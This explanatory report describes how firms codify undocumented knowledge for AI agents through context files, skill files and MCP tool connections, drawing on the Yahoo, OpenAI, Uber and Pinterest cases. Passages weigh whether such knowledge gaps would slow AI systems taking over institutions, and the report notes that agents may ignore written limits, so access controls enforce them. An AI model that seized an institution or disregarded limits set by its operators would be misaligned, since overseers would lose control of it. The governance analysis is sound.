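# How organizations are redesigning their processes so that AI agents can operate them

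## Why would undocumented knowledge keep AI agents from running an organization?

Companies and public bodies have begun to change how they record and arrange their work so that AI agents can do part of it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. While a chatbot given an overdue invoice might draft a polite reminder, an agent can look the invoice up in the accounting system, find that the customer has disputed one line, write to the account manager and hold the reminder back. To do this well, the agent needs a lot of information specific to the firm, such as which customers get leeway and who may grant it, and often nobody has written that down.

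Firms are trying to close the gap by writing up procedures that only their staff knew, connecting their internal software to agents through shared technical standards, and reducing the number of ways their staff do the same job. Some writers on AI see the gap as a reason why AI systems will be slow to run real institutions or take them over. The strength of that argument depends on what kind of knowledge is missing, and organizational researchers had terms for the different kinds long before AI agents existed.

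### What people know and have not written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His stock example was recognizing a face. Most people can pick out an acquaintance in a large crowd but cannot say how. Writers on firms now commonly use "tacit knowledge" in a broad sense, to mean what people know how to do but have not put, or cannot put, into words.

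Employees leave some knowledge undocumented because they have had no reason to write it down, and some because they cannot put it into words. An accounts clerk who knows that one supplier always puts the wrong tax code on its bills could explain this to a successor in a minute, but has never needed to. A salesperson who hears in a customer's voice that the contract is in danger may be unable to explain how they can tell. People discussing AI in organizations often treat these cases as the same, even though the clerk could document the tax code problem in a morning and the salesperson might never be able to document what they hear.

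Some of an organization's knowledge lies in its routines and in artifacts such as forms and files, beyond what its members know. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) draws on older research to describe routines as repeated patterns of action in which people depend on one another, stable enough to keep the work going but still able to vary. Closing the books at the end of the month is one example. Sales sends its figures late, the clerk enters an estimate, and the controller expects a correction on the third day. Each knows their own part, but interviewing all of them in turn could still miss how the parts fit together.

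Codification means turning knowledge into a form, such as text, data or code, that others can use without asking the person who has it. For example, someone codifies a clerk's tip about the tax code by adding it to the handbook or making it a rule in the accounting software.

Capture means gaining effective control of an institution without the consent of those entitled to direct it. For example, an office manager at a small charity who alone sets the board's agenda, runs the mailing lists and holds the password to the payment system can decide much of what the charity does, even though the board remains formally in charge.

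### Legibility, from forests to ticket systems

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott argued that governments come to know the people and land they govern by first simplifying them. States pressed families to take fixed surnames so that an official from elsewhere could match a person to a tax roll. Under local custom, one household might plough a field and another graze it after the harvest. States replaced such customs with land registers that listed a plot and an owner. Scott called their goal legibility, meaning that an outsider could read, count and manage a place from a desk.

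Scott's best-known example is the German forest, a story that software engineer Sean Goedecke retells in *Seeing like a software company*. Foresters controlled the undergrowth and planted a single species in rows so that an inspector could walk through and count the healthy trees. These forests yielded less wood and needed more work against disease, because the undergrowth had kept the soil healthy and a single parasite could now kill all the trees. States kept demanding them anyway. Goedecke's explanation is that a state that knows exactly how many trees it has can plan ahead, make large trade deals and reduce corruption, and that officials valued this more than the lost timber.

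Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical know-how that the foresters' tables left out. People acquire it by doing a thing many times in one place, as a harbour pilot learns the currents of one port. Formal plans depend on metis more than their designers tend to admit. One sign of this is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees do only what the written rules require. The Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* points out that such a strike can slow a company to a halt, because work is never as routine as the rules would lead management to believe.

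Goedecke describes the same split inside large software firms. Legible work there has an estimate and a paper trail, and it doesn't depend on any particular person being available. The rest relies on favours, unscheduled fixes and personal relationships. When an engineer needs a one-line change to code that another team owns, the official route is to add a request to that team's planning queue, where it can wait weeks or months. In practice the engineer messages someone on the other team, who makes the change immediately and may not record it. How well this works depends on how well liked the engineer is, which a company can't plan for. Goedecke writes from experience and offers no measurements, and some readers of the essay doubted that legibility benefits anyone beyond a small set of leaders. Still, an agent that searches the ticket system will find the official process and perhaps no record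 that engineers can get changes made faster by messaging a colleague.

Something is legible to an AI agent when people have recorded it and made it available so that the agent can find it, interpret it and act on it. Any of these three steps can fail on its own. A refund policy may sit in a file on one manager's laptop, where no agent can find it. It may be on the shared drive but full of abbreviations that only the refunds desk understands. Or the agent may find and understand the policy but have no permission to issue a refund.

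People get around such obstacles by asking a colleague. Agents depend far more on what someone has set up for them. Liu argues that trust, identity and socialization hold human organizations together, while groups of agents rely on "context architecture", meaning prompts, stored memory, data formats, tools and permissions. Context is the information an AI model has in front of it while it works on a task. Liu notes that agents drop context when they hand work to one another, and that they treat compressed summaries as authoritative, so even a caveat that someone wrote down can be lost two steps later.

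Legibility to agents also differs from Scott's kind in who reads the simplified picture. In Scott's example, the state that simplified the forest also read the tables describing it. Software can now both produce the simplified picture and act on it, and the Belfer Center essay warns that the picture may then be legible to someone or something other than the person in charge.

### A company that mapped itself

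Whoever deploys an agent may find that nobody can explain how the whole organization works. Ruthanne Huising, who studies organizations at Emlyon Business School in France, offers evidence of this in *Moving off the Map* (2019), a study of employees on change teams who built detailed maps of their own organization's processes. Ethan Mollick, a management scholar, retells the study in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, an essay for the newsletter One Useful Thing. The teams traced the work from raw materials to finished goods and found entire processes whose output nobody used, semi-official workarounds, and repeated duplication of effort.

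Some team members hoped that one or two people at the top knew about all this. After one manager walked the chief executive through the map, the chief executive laid his head on the table and called what he had seen "even more fucked up than I imagined". In Huising's account, he was conceding both that he lacked control of the operation and that his understanding of it had been imaginary.

The mapmakers had thought of the organization as stable and deliberately designed by others, but they came to see that people kept producing it through everyday interactions. Their central jobs now seemed less effective than they had imagined, and even seemed to reproduce the inefficiencies. According to *Moving off the Map*, they chose to move to peripheral roles from which they felt able to push for change across the organization.

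Huising worked inductively from these employees' experiences, so the study cannot show how common such ignorance is. UX Magazine's *The Map Is Not the System* describes a similar case in government. When California's unemployment system was overwhelmed during the pandemic, staff at every level, including executives, assured outside troubleshooters that people who needed help could phone the call center. The troubleshooters visited it and found a large room of empty cubicles and one man, who was confused about why they had come.

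The "garbage can" model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972, treats this sort of disorder as normal. In the model, problems, solutions and decision-makers mix together, and decisions often come from how they happen to meet rather than from a rational procedure. Mollick cautions that it is easy to take this too far, since organizations do have structures that matter, even if people negotiated them over the years and recorded them badly.

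The mapping study has both discouraging and encouraging implications for AI agents. The teams had nobody to ask, and anyone who relied on the official picture would have gone wrong. But the teams still built their map, since much of what nobody knew could be put into words and just hadn't been collected. Such a map may not stay accurate for long if people remake the organization every day.

### The sceptical argument

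From observations like these one can build an argument that institutions will hold AI back. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Running an institution, or seizing one and keeping it working, takes knowledge specific to that institution.
2. Most of this knowledge is absent from the data on which developers train AI models.
3. Current AI systems learn slowly from few examples, so they cannot pick the knowledge up on the job as a new employee would.
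4. Institutions will therefore slow AI systems down, however capable those systems are elsewhere.

This argument combines several people's views, and most of them hold only part of it. Prakash (2026), in *Architecting for the Knowledge You Can't Capture*, calls tacit knowledge the hardest requirement in enterprise AI, which is close to premise 2. Mollick also lists unwritten rules and undocumented processes among the things that make AI hard for firms to adopt, and then asks whether agents trained purely on results would need to understand the processes at all.

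The fullest case for premise 3 came from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, drew on about a hundred hours of trying to get language models to help produce the show. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a capable person can.) Patel rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, but they did not improve with practice, as a human editor does over months by noticing small things. A model might pick up Patel's taste by the fourth paragraph of a shared draft, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

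Patel thought written instructions did not solve this. No one would learn the saxophone from a teacher who let each student try once, sent them away at the first mistake, and handed the next student a page of notes. Even in programming, which Patel thought unusually well suited to text, a coding agent would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the agent's summary of the session left out the reason for it. If Patel was right, an agent would miss some of what an employee learns even after a firm had documented it carefully.

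Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment on Patel's essay that learning on the job is very useful, but doubted that people and models learn in fundamentally different ways. He argued that people probably learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could do the same for a model. Models learn less from each example and are worse at judging their own work, he wrote, but both weaknesses were already shrinking.

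Part of Patel's essay is now out of date. In it, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December 2025, Patel still wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that learning at that level might take another five to ten years. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel changed position and predicted that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

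Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits them at work. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, Patel said, "but it can't be my video editor". However, Patel now expected that AI systems would soon do AI research, where results are easy to check, and that this research would supply the missing abilities. Not everyone expects this so soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), hosted by Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, arguing the other side, put the chance above 50%.

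So premise 3 still describes current models, and the disagreement is about how long it will. But the argument depends equally on premise 2. If someone has recorded a fact where the agent looks, the model can have it in its context even if it didn't learn it in training. That would be enough for the clerk's tax code, whether or not it would be for the saxophone.

AI developers will determine how fast models learn, but institutions largely decide how much of their knowledge stays unrecorded. This barrier may therefore shrink if firms find it worthwhile to record more. Doing so could also weaken their control, because undocumented knowledge hinders a usurper as well as a helpful agent. In one of Scott's cases, from wartime Amsterdam, the city's careful records served an occupying power.

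## How do firms write down what their employees know for AI agents?

Software teams have published some of the most detailed accounts of writing for agents, partly because a software project already consists of text files that an agent can open. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product by having Codex, the company's coding agent, write everything, including the code, tests and documentation. The engineers set the tasks and decided what counted as good work. The "harness" is the set of instructions, tools and checks that keep an agent's work on course.

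### A repository written for its agent

The team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository, the shared store of a project's files and their change history. Five months later the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The team began with three engineers, who averaged 3.5 merged pull requests each per day, and later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

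Early progress was slower than the team had expected because, Lopopolo says, Codex was capable enough but lacked tools and a clear account of how the product should fit together. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers asked what it was missing and had it add that to the repository as a tool, a check or a document, rather than writing the code themselves.

For documentation they first tried one big instruction file, AGENTS.md. Lopopolo gives four reasons why it failed:

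- It filled the model's context and left less room for the task and the code, so the agent missed important constraints or worked towards the wrong ones.
- It marked so much as important that the agent could not tell what mattered, and fell back on copying whatever patterns it found nearby.
- Its rules went out of date. The agent could not tell which ones still held, and people stopped maintaining the file.
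- As a single block of text, it gave automatic checks little to work with, so nobody could easily verify that it was complete and current.

The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents. It points to a folder of documents, which the team treats as the authoritative record. The folder holds product specifications, design documents marked with whether someone has verified them, and a page that grades the quality of each part of the product. It also holds plans for larger pieces of work, with a log of the decisions made. An agent changing the sign-up page can follow the short file to the specification for new users without opening the notes on the database. Patel found that a coding agent's summary left out the reason for a change. The logs can preserve that reason if someone enters it.

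Automatic checks test whether the documents are up to date, link to one another and follow the expected structure. A "doc-gardening" agent also runs regularly to find documents that no longer match what the code does and propose repairs. Most office procedures have no code to compare the documents with. For example, a program can't run a refund policy to find out whether the refunds desk still follows it.

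Lopopolo's general rule is that whatever an agent cannot access in its context while it works "effectively doesn't exist". Codex had no access to Google Docs, chat threads or what people remembered. If the engineers settled a design question on Slack, someone had to add the decision to the repository. Otherwise, Codex would lack that information, just as an employee who joined three months later would.

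Documents alone did not keep the code in order. Codex copied the patterns it found, including bad ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The engineers then put their standards into the repository as explicit rules and had agents look for violations in the background. When a written rule did not change what Codex did, they turned it into an automatic check with an error message that explained how to fix the violation. In a talk also titled *Harness Engineering*, Lopopolo describes a check that requires every network call to have a time limit and a way to retry. Such a check gives the agent the rule at the moment the agent breaks it, when an instruction from the start of a long session may have dropped out of its context.

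Lopopolo warns that the agent's ability to take a feature from a single prompt to a merged change depends heavily on this repository's structure and tools, and that others should not expect the same result without similar investment. The team also doesn't know how well code written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a commentary for the software consultancy Thoughtworks, adds that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler also found no account of how the team verified that the product did what it should. Lopopolo describes Codex launching the application and filming a bug before and after the repair, but gives no figures for how many bugs went undetected.

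The empty repository made the job easier because the team could record each decision as it made it and had no twenty-year-old workarounds to uncover. Older organizations lack this advantage, and Böckeler doubts that fitting a harness to an old, irregular codebase would always be worth the effort.

### Context files and skill files

AGENTS.md is a context file, a file of standing instructions that an agent reads before working. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, according to the AGENTS.md website. It has no required sections, so whoever writes the file decides what to include. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026), a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, suggests asking whether each instruction would change what the agent does.

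"Follow best practices" fails that test, but a line in the file of the open-source project Kubo passes it. The line tells agents to build the program with the project's own command, because the standard command for its programming language leaves out settings that Kubo needs. Kearns points out that an experienced programmer could reasonably choose the standard command and be wrong. Like the clerk's tax code, such a fact is easy to write down.

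Context files can also set limits on an agent, such as which files it must not edit and what to edit instead, or which actions need a person's approval. In the file for one of Microsoft's Azure toolkits, these actions include releases and license changes. An agent may ignore written limits, so Kearns advises teams to also enforce them through access controls and automatic checks. A large project can keep several context files in different folders. If two conflict, the one nearest to the file the agent is editing takes precedence, and a direct instruction from the user overrides both.

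A context file takes up space in every session, even when the task doesn't need it. Skill files mostly avoid this problem. A skill file is a reusable written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) compares writing one to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. According to its *Building agents with Skills*, product managers, analysts and other specialists who are not engineers already write skills for their own work.

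Each skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, and the agent loads the skill in stages. At the start of a session, the agent sees only the name and a short description of each skill. If a description fits the task, the agent reads the full instructions in SKILL.md. These may point to further files, which the agent opens only if it needs them, or to scripts, which it can run without reading. In Anthropic's skill for PDF documents, the instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, so an agent that only has to read a PDF never loads them.

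According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable* (2026), a skill's name and description take up about 100 tokens, and its main instructions take up under 5,000. (A token is a unit of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one.) An agent with a hundred skills would therefore start with about 10,000 tokens of names and descriptions. Using two of the skills would bring the total to about 20,000 at most, whereas loading all hundred in full could take 500,000.

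Some models could hold that much, since the largest context windows now run to millions of tokens. But models do worse as irrelevant text builds up, as Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, points out. Bakal expresses the aim as a ratio, which the paper terms knowledge density:

ρ(k, τ) = v(k, τ) / c(k)

Here v is the value of a document k for a task τ, and c is the number of tokens in the document. Because the value depends on the task, the same page can be very useful to an agent closing the month's books and useless to one handling a refund. If both agents are given the same long manual, each also gets pages it doesn't need.

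An agent that loads skills by description may never open one whose description doesn't match the request. For example, it might not open a skill described as covering "customer returns" when a customer asks for a "credit note". Skill authors often get such details wrong. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong (2026) analyzed 238 real skills, collected authoring advice from 29 sources, and built a program to detect breaches of that advice. More than 99% of the SKILL.md files it checked had at least one breach, and the faults rarely disappeared as the skills evolved, which suggests that few authors go back to fix them. A breach doesn't prove that a skill fails, and experiments on whether context files and skills improve agents' work have given mixed results.

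### Rewriting an older company's knowledge

Yahoo is a better test than OpenAI's empty repository because its practices had built up over more than twenty years. Bakal, who works there, says the company's knowledge was scattered across code repositories, internal wikis, operating instructions, chat channels and people's memories. When engineers asked an AI assistant how to put a service into operation, they got generic advice that broke Yahoo's rules and had to correct it.

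Bakal's proposal, "knowledge activation", has three stages. The first is codification. In the second, compression, authors cut the material down to what an agent needs in order to act. In the third, injection, software delivers the right piece when a task calls for it. Each piece is a skill with seven parts:

- what the skill is for and when to use it
- the steps to follow, including known mistakes
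- the tools to use
- which team owns the system and what else depends on it
- permissions, approvals and limits
- what to do next after success or failure, and whom to ask
- validators, which are scripts that check whether the conditions for acting hold and whether the action worked

In Bakal's sample skill for releasing new software, the agent first sends 5% of traffic to the new version, watches the error rate for ten minutes, and reverses the release if the rate passes a threshold. It may act only on weekdays between 09:00 and 16:00 UTC, needs a person's approval for the most critical services, and contacts the team lead if it lacks permission. Standard operating procedures, an organization's written instructions for recurring tasks, often leave some of this out because an experienced employee can work out who owns a service or whom to call.

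Yahoo's team produced 87 skills and had them in use within 57 days. It could work this fast because much of the material was already in documents written for people. "We did not invent Yahoo's organizational standards. We codified them," Bakal writes. Each skill also had to cite an authoritative source, so an engineer's undocumented habit would be harder to include.

The team also used the agent's failures to find what was missing. When a skill gave a wrong or incomplete answer, an engineer could file a report, and the team dealt with all 26 reports. If no skill fitted the request, the agent could search the company's documents, and the engineer could propose the result as a new skill. Anthropic likewise advises authors to try an agent on typical tasks first and write skills for the places where it struggles. *The steps nobody thought to write down* (Friesen, 2026) reports that agent trials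 at Teknion, an office furniture maker, keep uncovering undocumented work. Studying failures may reveal knowledge that interviews would miss, since people often forget to mention what they do without thinking. But it finds only the gaps that lead to an error someone notices.

Bakal surveyed 67 Yahoo engineers, and the 40 who were actively using the skills said the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the survey had no comparison group, half of the active users had received a better AI model in the same period, and 21 of the 40 worked in the unit that maintained the skills. About 12% of Yahoo's roughly 2,000 engineers had installed the skills.

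Bakal reports several problems at Yahoo. Some engineers kept month-old copies of the skills, which could give old guidance without any sign that it was out of date. Other units had begun to publish their own skills, and the agent sometimes picked the wrong team's version. At other times it used the company's search tool first and skipped the skills altogether. Yahoo had no general way to settle which version an agent should follow.

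### Onboarding, sales and personnel decisions

Firms also write skills for work that has little to do with code. OpenAI's *How AI-native companies turn workflows into operating capability* (2026) describes three startups that have done something like this. Basis, which makes AI agents for accounting firms, went through its first-day onboarding once and turned it into a skill. Codex now welcomes new employees, explains the company's main concepts and sets up their software. The process takes 30 minutes, down from two hours. If new questions or exceptions come up, the personnel team edits the skill before the next group arrives.

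Exa Labs, which builds web search for AI agents, wanted its search tool to be available wherever developers might use it. Staff used to look for suitable projects, gather background and coordinate the work by hand. The steps were much the same for each project, so the company wrote them down for Codex, a coding agent. Codex now finds suitable projects, writes the code and tests it, and people review the result before it ships.

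At Clay, which makes sales software, one employee set up a separate agent for each customer account. Every night the agents read emails, call records, Slack messages and customer files and update a folder on each account. The agents do most of the writing, using records that people created for other purposes. In the morning, a coordinating agent turns the changes into a short list of priorities. Clay says this saves the employee about an hour of sorting through messages each night.

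OpenAI sells the agent that Basis and Exa use, and it mentions no errors or failed attempts at any of the three companies. Still, the cases fit its advice to write a "job description" for each agent, stating what starts the work, what result is expected, which tools and permissions the agent has, what evidence it must produce and where it must stop for a person. Such a description is easiest to write for a job like first-day onboarding, which has known steps and a clear end.

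Jobs that depend on judgment are harder to describe. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 61 full-time professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management. Each worked through a simulated case from their own occupation. In the human resources case, an employee complained privately about a manager and asked that nothing go on file. In the sales case, a customer wanted a larger discount than the salesperson could approve, and granting it might set a precedent for other accounts.

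Participants wrote down what they would do, explained their reasoning, and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model extracted facts, procedures and conditions from their responses and assembled a preview of a skill, which participants could correct. They generally changed little, perhaps because the preview was accurate, or perhaps because people find it hard to spot what is missing from a description of their own judgment. The study does not show which, because Song and colleagues did not test whether an agent using the finished skills handled similar cases well.

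The researchers told participants, at random, that either AI systems or human professionals would reuse the material. In the AI group, 23 of 30 agreed to share, compared with 30 of 31 in the human group. Those who hesitated about AI mentioned losing control and being replaced. Of the 23 who agreed, 87% shared their written decisions and 87% their reasoning, but only 65% shared their conversations. The group is too small to be certain of this gap, though a similar one appeared among people sharing with humans. Participants said that conversations contain personal feelings and private feedback, and that others could take them out of context. One participant thought the extracted skills would be good enough for simple conversations but not for "anything that requires interpreting nuance".

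The participants were paid volunteers in a simulation, and they could say no. An employer can also record work directly instead of having it written down. Meta did this when it began collecting employees' activity to train AI, which led to a backlash among its staff.

### An invented example: "ask Maria if the customer is a hospital"

Suppose a firm sells surgical gloves and other medical supplies. Its written policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and a clerk who describes the job for an agent repeats that rule. During a trial, the agent refuses a hospital's request on day 45. The clerk objects that you have to ask Maria if the customer is a hospital. Maria manages the hospital accounts, and she explains that hospital storerooms often open boxes weeks after they arrive and so discover faults late. The firm adds her explanation to the refund skill, along with a new rule:

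| Part of the rule | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Condition | The customer's record has the type "hospital", and the request arrives 31 to 90 days after delivery. |
| Authority | The hospital accounts manager, currently Maria, may approve up to $5,000. The agent may not approve these refunds itself. |
| Escalation path | If the manager has not answered within one working day, or the sum is above $5,000, the agent sends the case to the head of sales. Until someone decides, it tells the customer that the request is under review, and neither pays nor refuses. |
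| Test case | A hospital asks for $1,200 back after 45 days. The agent should send the case to the hospital accounts manager and pay nothing yet. A dental clinic that makes the same request should get the standard refusal. |

An agent or a new clerk can follow this rule, but it applies only to customers whose record has the right label. The clerk would have treated a hospice or a university's teaching clinic as a hospital without thinking, while the agent will refuse them until someone notices and widens the condition.

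The rule also records whom to ask but not how Maria decides. She may consider how often a hospital claims late, whether its contract is up for renewal, and whether the person asking is new to the job. The firm could log her decisions for a year and turn the ones that follow a pattern into more rules. Some of her other decisions may depend on impressions she can't explain, and for those the agent will still need her or someone like her.

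When the clerk had a question for Maria, the two used to talk. The clerk might mention that three hospitals had complained about the same batch of gloves, and Maria might say that one of those hospitals was thinking of changing supplier. An approval request with only a yes and a no button leaves out both pieces of news. Such exchanges also resemble the material that participants in the study by Song and colleagues were least willing to share.

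Writing the exception down turns it from a favour the clerk and Maria did for hospitals, case by case, into a rule the finance department can see. Finance can then ask why dental clinics don't get the same treatment. The firm may be glad of that, or it may cancel an exception that had been keeping good customers.

It took all this work to write down one remark by one clerk, and a refunds desk may have dozens like it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes skills drawn from human experts as precise but slow to grow and maintain. The tests help only partly with maintenance, because they check where the agent sends a case and not what happens to it there. If Maria leaves and her successor turns down every hospital's request, the agent will still pass both tests.

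## How do protocols such as MCP connect agents to a firm's internal tools?

To apply the written refund rule, the agent at the medical supplies firm must be able to look up the delivery date in the order system and the customer's type in the customer database, and to send the case to Maria.

Most business software already has an application programming interface (API) that lets other programs request data or actions. But every API works differently, so developers have often written a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a system. A firm with 12 agent applications and 40 internal systems could need 12 × 40 = 480 connectors. If all the applications and systems use the same protocol, each needs only one adapter, for a total of 12 + 40 = 52. Adding a system then requires one adapter instead of up to 12 connectors.

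The saving is smaller in practice, since few firms want to connect every application to every system. Firms also have to decide what each agent may do with its connections. At Pinterest, implementing the shared protocol took less engineering effort than the permissions, deployment and monitoring around it, according to ByteByteGo's *How Pinterest Built a Production MCP Ecosystem*.

### One question, step by step

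The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools and data sources. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application an employee uses, such as a chat program or a coding agent, and it coordinates the AI model. An MCP server is a program that gives agents access to a system's functions and data. The host creates a separate component, called a client, to communicate with each server, so a host that uses both the accounting system's server and the customer database's server runs two clients.

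Suppose a finance employee asks an agent, "Which invoices over 60 days are unpaid?", and the firm has an MCP server for its accounting system. The request goes through six stages:

1. The client contacts the server. If it has no proof of permission yet, the server refuses and tells it how to find the firm's login service. The employee logs in through a browser and agrees to let the application read invoices. The client receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to every later request.
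2. The client requests the list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which specifies what inputs the tool takes and in what form. The list can depend on the employee's permissions, so someone in the warehouse might get no finance tools at all.
3. The host puts the tool definitions into the model's context along with the question. The model picks the tool whose description fits and fills in the inputs.
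4. The host may show the employee the proposed call and wait for approval. The client then sends it to the server.
5. The server checks that the token is valid for this server and covers reading invoices. It also checks the inputs, then turns the call into a query that the accounting system can run.
6. The server returns the matching invoices. The host adds them to the model's context, and the model writes the answer.

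The model writes a request, and ordinary software determines whether to carry it out, so the model never contacts the accounting system directly. If the model later tries to write off one of the invoices with a read-only token, the server can reply with the name of the missing permission, and the client can ask the employee to grant it. If the model enters an input incorrectly, such as a date in the wrong format, the server can explain the error so the model can correct the call and try again. The server receives only what the host sends it and cannot access the full conversation or the other servers.

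Some of these protections depend on the firm. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the login procedure optional, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

### The knowledge in a tool description

The employee's question is ambiguous, because "over 60 days" could mean 60 days after the firm sent the invoice or 60 days after payment was due. If customers have 30 days to pay, an invoice from 70 days ago is only 40 days overdue. It belongs on the list under the first reading and not under the second. The firm's accountants know which reading the company uses. The model has to get it from somewhere, and the obvious place is the definition of the tool:

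| Part of the definition | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Name | find_unpaid_invoices |
| Description | Lists invoices with any amount still to pay, including part-paid ones. Counts days from the due date. Leaves out invoices that the customer has disputed, because the account manager handles those. |
| Input schema | Minimum days overdue: a whole number, required. Include disputed invoices: yes or no, optional. |

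Each sentence of this invented description records a convention that a new clerk would otherwise learn from colleagues. If the description read only "gets unpaid invoices", the agent would still produce a plausible list, and the employee might not notice that it used the wrong date. Whoever writes an MCP server is therefore documenting some of the firm's knowledge, even if they think of the job as just connecting systems.

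Language models can draft the tool descriptions. Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, and its teams had built hundreds of separate connectors before it adopted MCP. Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, a write-up of a 2026 talk by two Uber managers, explains that a model now turns the services' technical interface definitions into tool descriptions. The team that owns a service chooses which tools to offer and can refine the wording. An interface definition gives the names and types of the data fields, but it may well leave out conventions such as which date the collections staff count from, so the owners still have to supply them.

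Rush Tehrani, one of the two speakers, called skills "recipes for using MCPs". Unlike a tool description, which covers one tool, a skill can specify which tools the agent should use and in what order. For example, it can have the agent check for a dispute before sending a payment reminder.

Tool definitions take up context, as instruction files do. GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories, offers hundreds of tools. Engineers at Sierra, a company that builds AI agents for other businesses, found that their agents spent a lot of time searching these tools and that long responses filled the context. persistent.info's *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary* (2026) recounts that they gave the agents GitHub's command-line program instead, with read-only access to certain repositories. That program was already well represented in the models' training data. Uber is building a tool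 that finds and loads other tools on demand, much as agents load skills.

### From one company's project to a shared standard

Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, arguing that even the most capable models were cut off from the data they needed and that every new source required its own connector. The release included ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other common systems. The payments company Block was among the first to adopt it.

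By December 2025, Anthropic's competitors supported the protocol in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. They had a practical reason to do so, since a server written for one AI application can also work with the others.

That month Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it had set up with Block and OpenAI within the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI contributed the AGENTS.md format for context files. *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists eight founding members at the $350,000 top tier: the three founders plus Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. MCP's maintainers, who include employees of companies that sell AI products, still decide what goes into the protocol.

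In July 2026 the maintainers of MCP published its largest revision since launch. Previously, a client and a server opened a session, and later requests had to reach the same copy of the server or one with access to shared records of the session. This was awkward for large firms, which run many copies of a server and spread requests among them. Each request now carries all the information needed to process it, so any copy can respond. If a job takes several calls, the server can issue a reference number, which the model includes in the next call.

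The revision also tightened the login procedure, and an accompanying extension lets companies manage access centrally. An administrator approves a server once, and employees get access according to their group in the company's existing login system. This suits a firm with 40 servers better than asking each employee to approve every one.

Firms that build on a protocol also need to know that it will stay stable. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026), a Microsoft engineer and one of MCP's maintainers, points to a new rule that the maintainers must wait at least twelve months after declaring a feature obsolete before removing it. The July revision itself required some developers to rewrite their software, especially those who had relied on sessions. In November 2026 the maintainers announced on the Model Context Protocol blog that they would publish new versions every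 six months, with the next due on 30 March 2027.

### What the adoption figures measure

In December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript software kits for building with MCP. By July 2026 monthly downloads had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), while the maintainers put them at close to half a billion on the Model Context Protocol blog. Anthropic's directory for Claude grew from about 75 connectors to more than 950 servers over the same months.

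These figures show that developers are building with MCP on a large scale, but they are a poor measure of how much work agents do with it inside firms. Automated systems often download the same package again each time they test a program, so one project can account for thousands of downloads. A company can also download the package once and use it for a server that its whole staff depends on. Counts of public servers leave out the private ones that connect agents to payroll or invoices.

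Reports from users come closer to measuring actual work. Honeycomb, which makes software for investigating faults in computer systems, says on the Model Context Protocol blog that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month. *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025) draws on accounts from more than 40 developers and reports that both startups and companies in regulated industries such as aerospace use MCP. Neither source shows how common this use is across the economy.

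### Who decides what agents may reach

Large firms usually restrict which tools their teams can connect to agents. Pinterest, for example, keeps a central registry of MCP servers, and only servers in it are approved for regular use. Every server beyond a one-off experiment must have a team that owns it and pass a security review and a legal and privacy review. Some also need a review specific to generative AI. Wang, a software engineer at Pinterest, writes that these reviews determine which groups of employees may use the server.

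Pinterest chose to build many small servers, each for a single system, over one large one. This keeps the tool lists short and lets the company set different access rules for each server. For example, most employees use the chat application that connects to the server for Presto, a program for querying large databases, but that server accepts requests only from approved groups such as advertising, finance and certain infrastructure teams.

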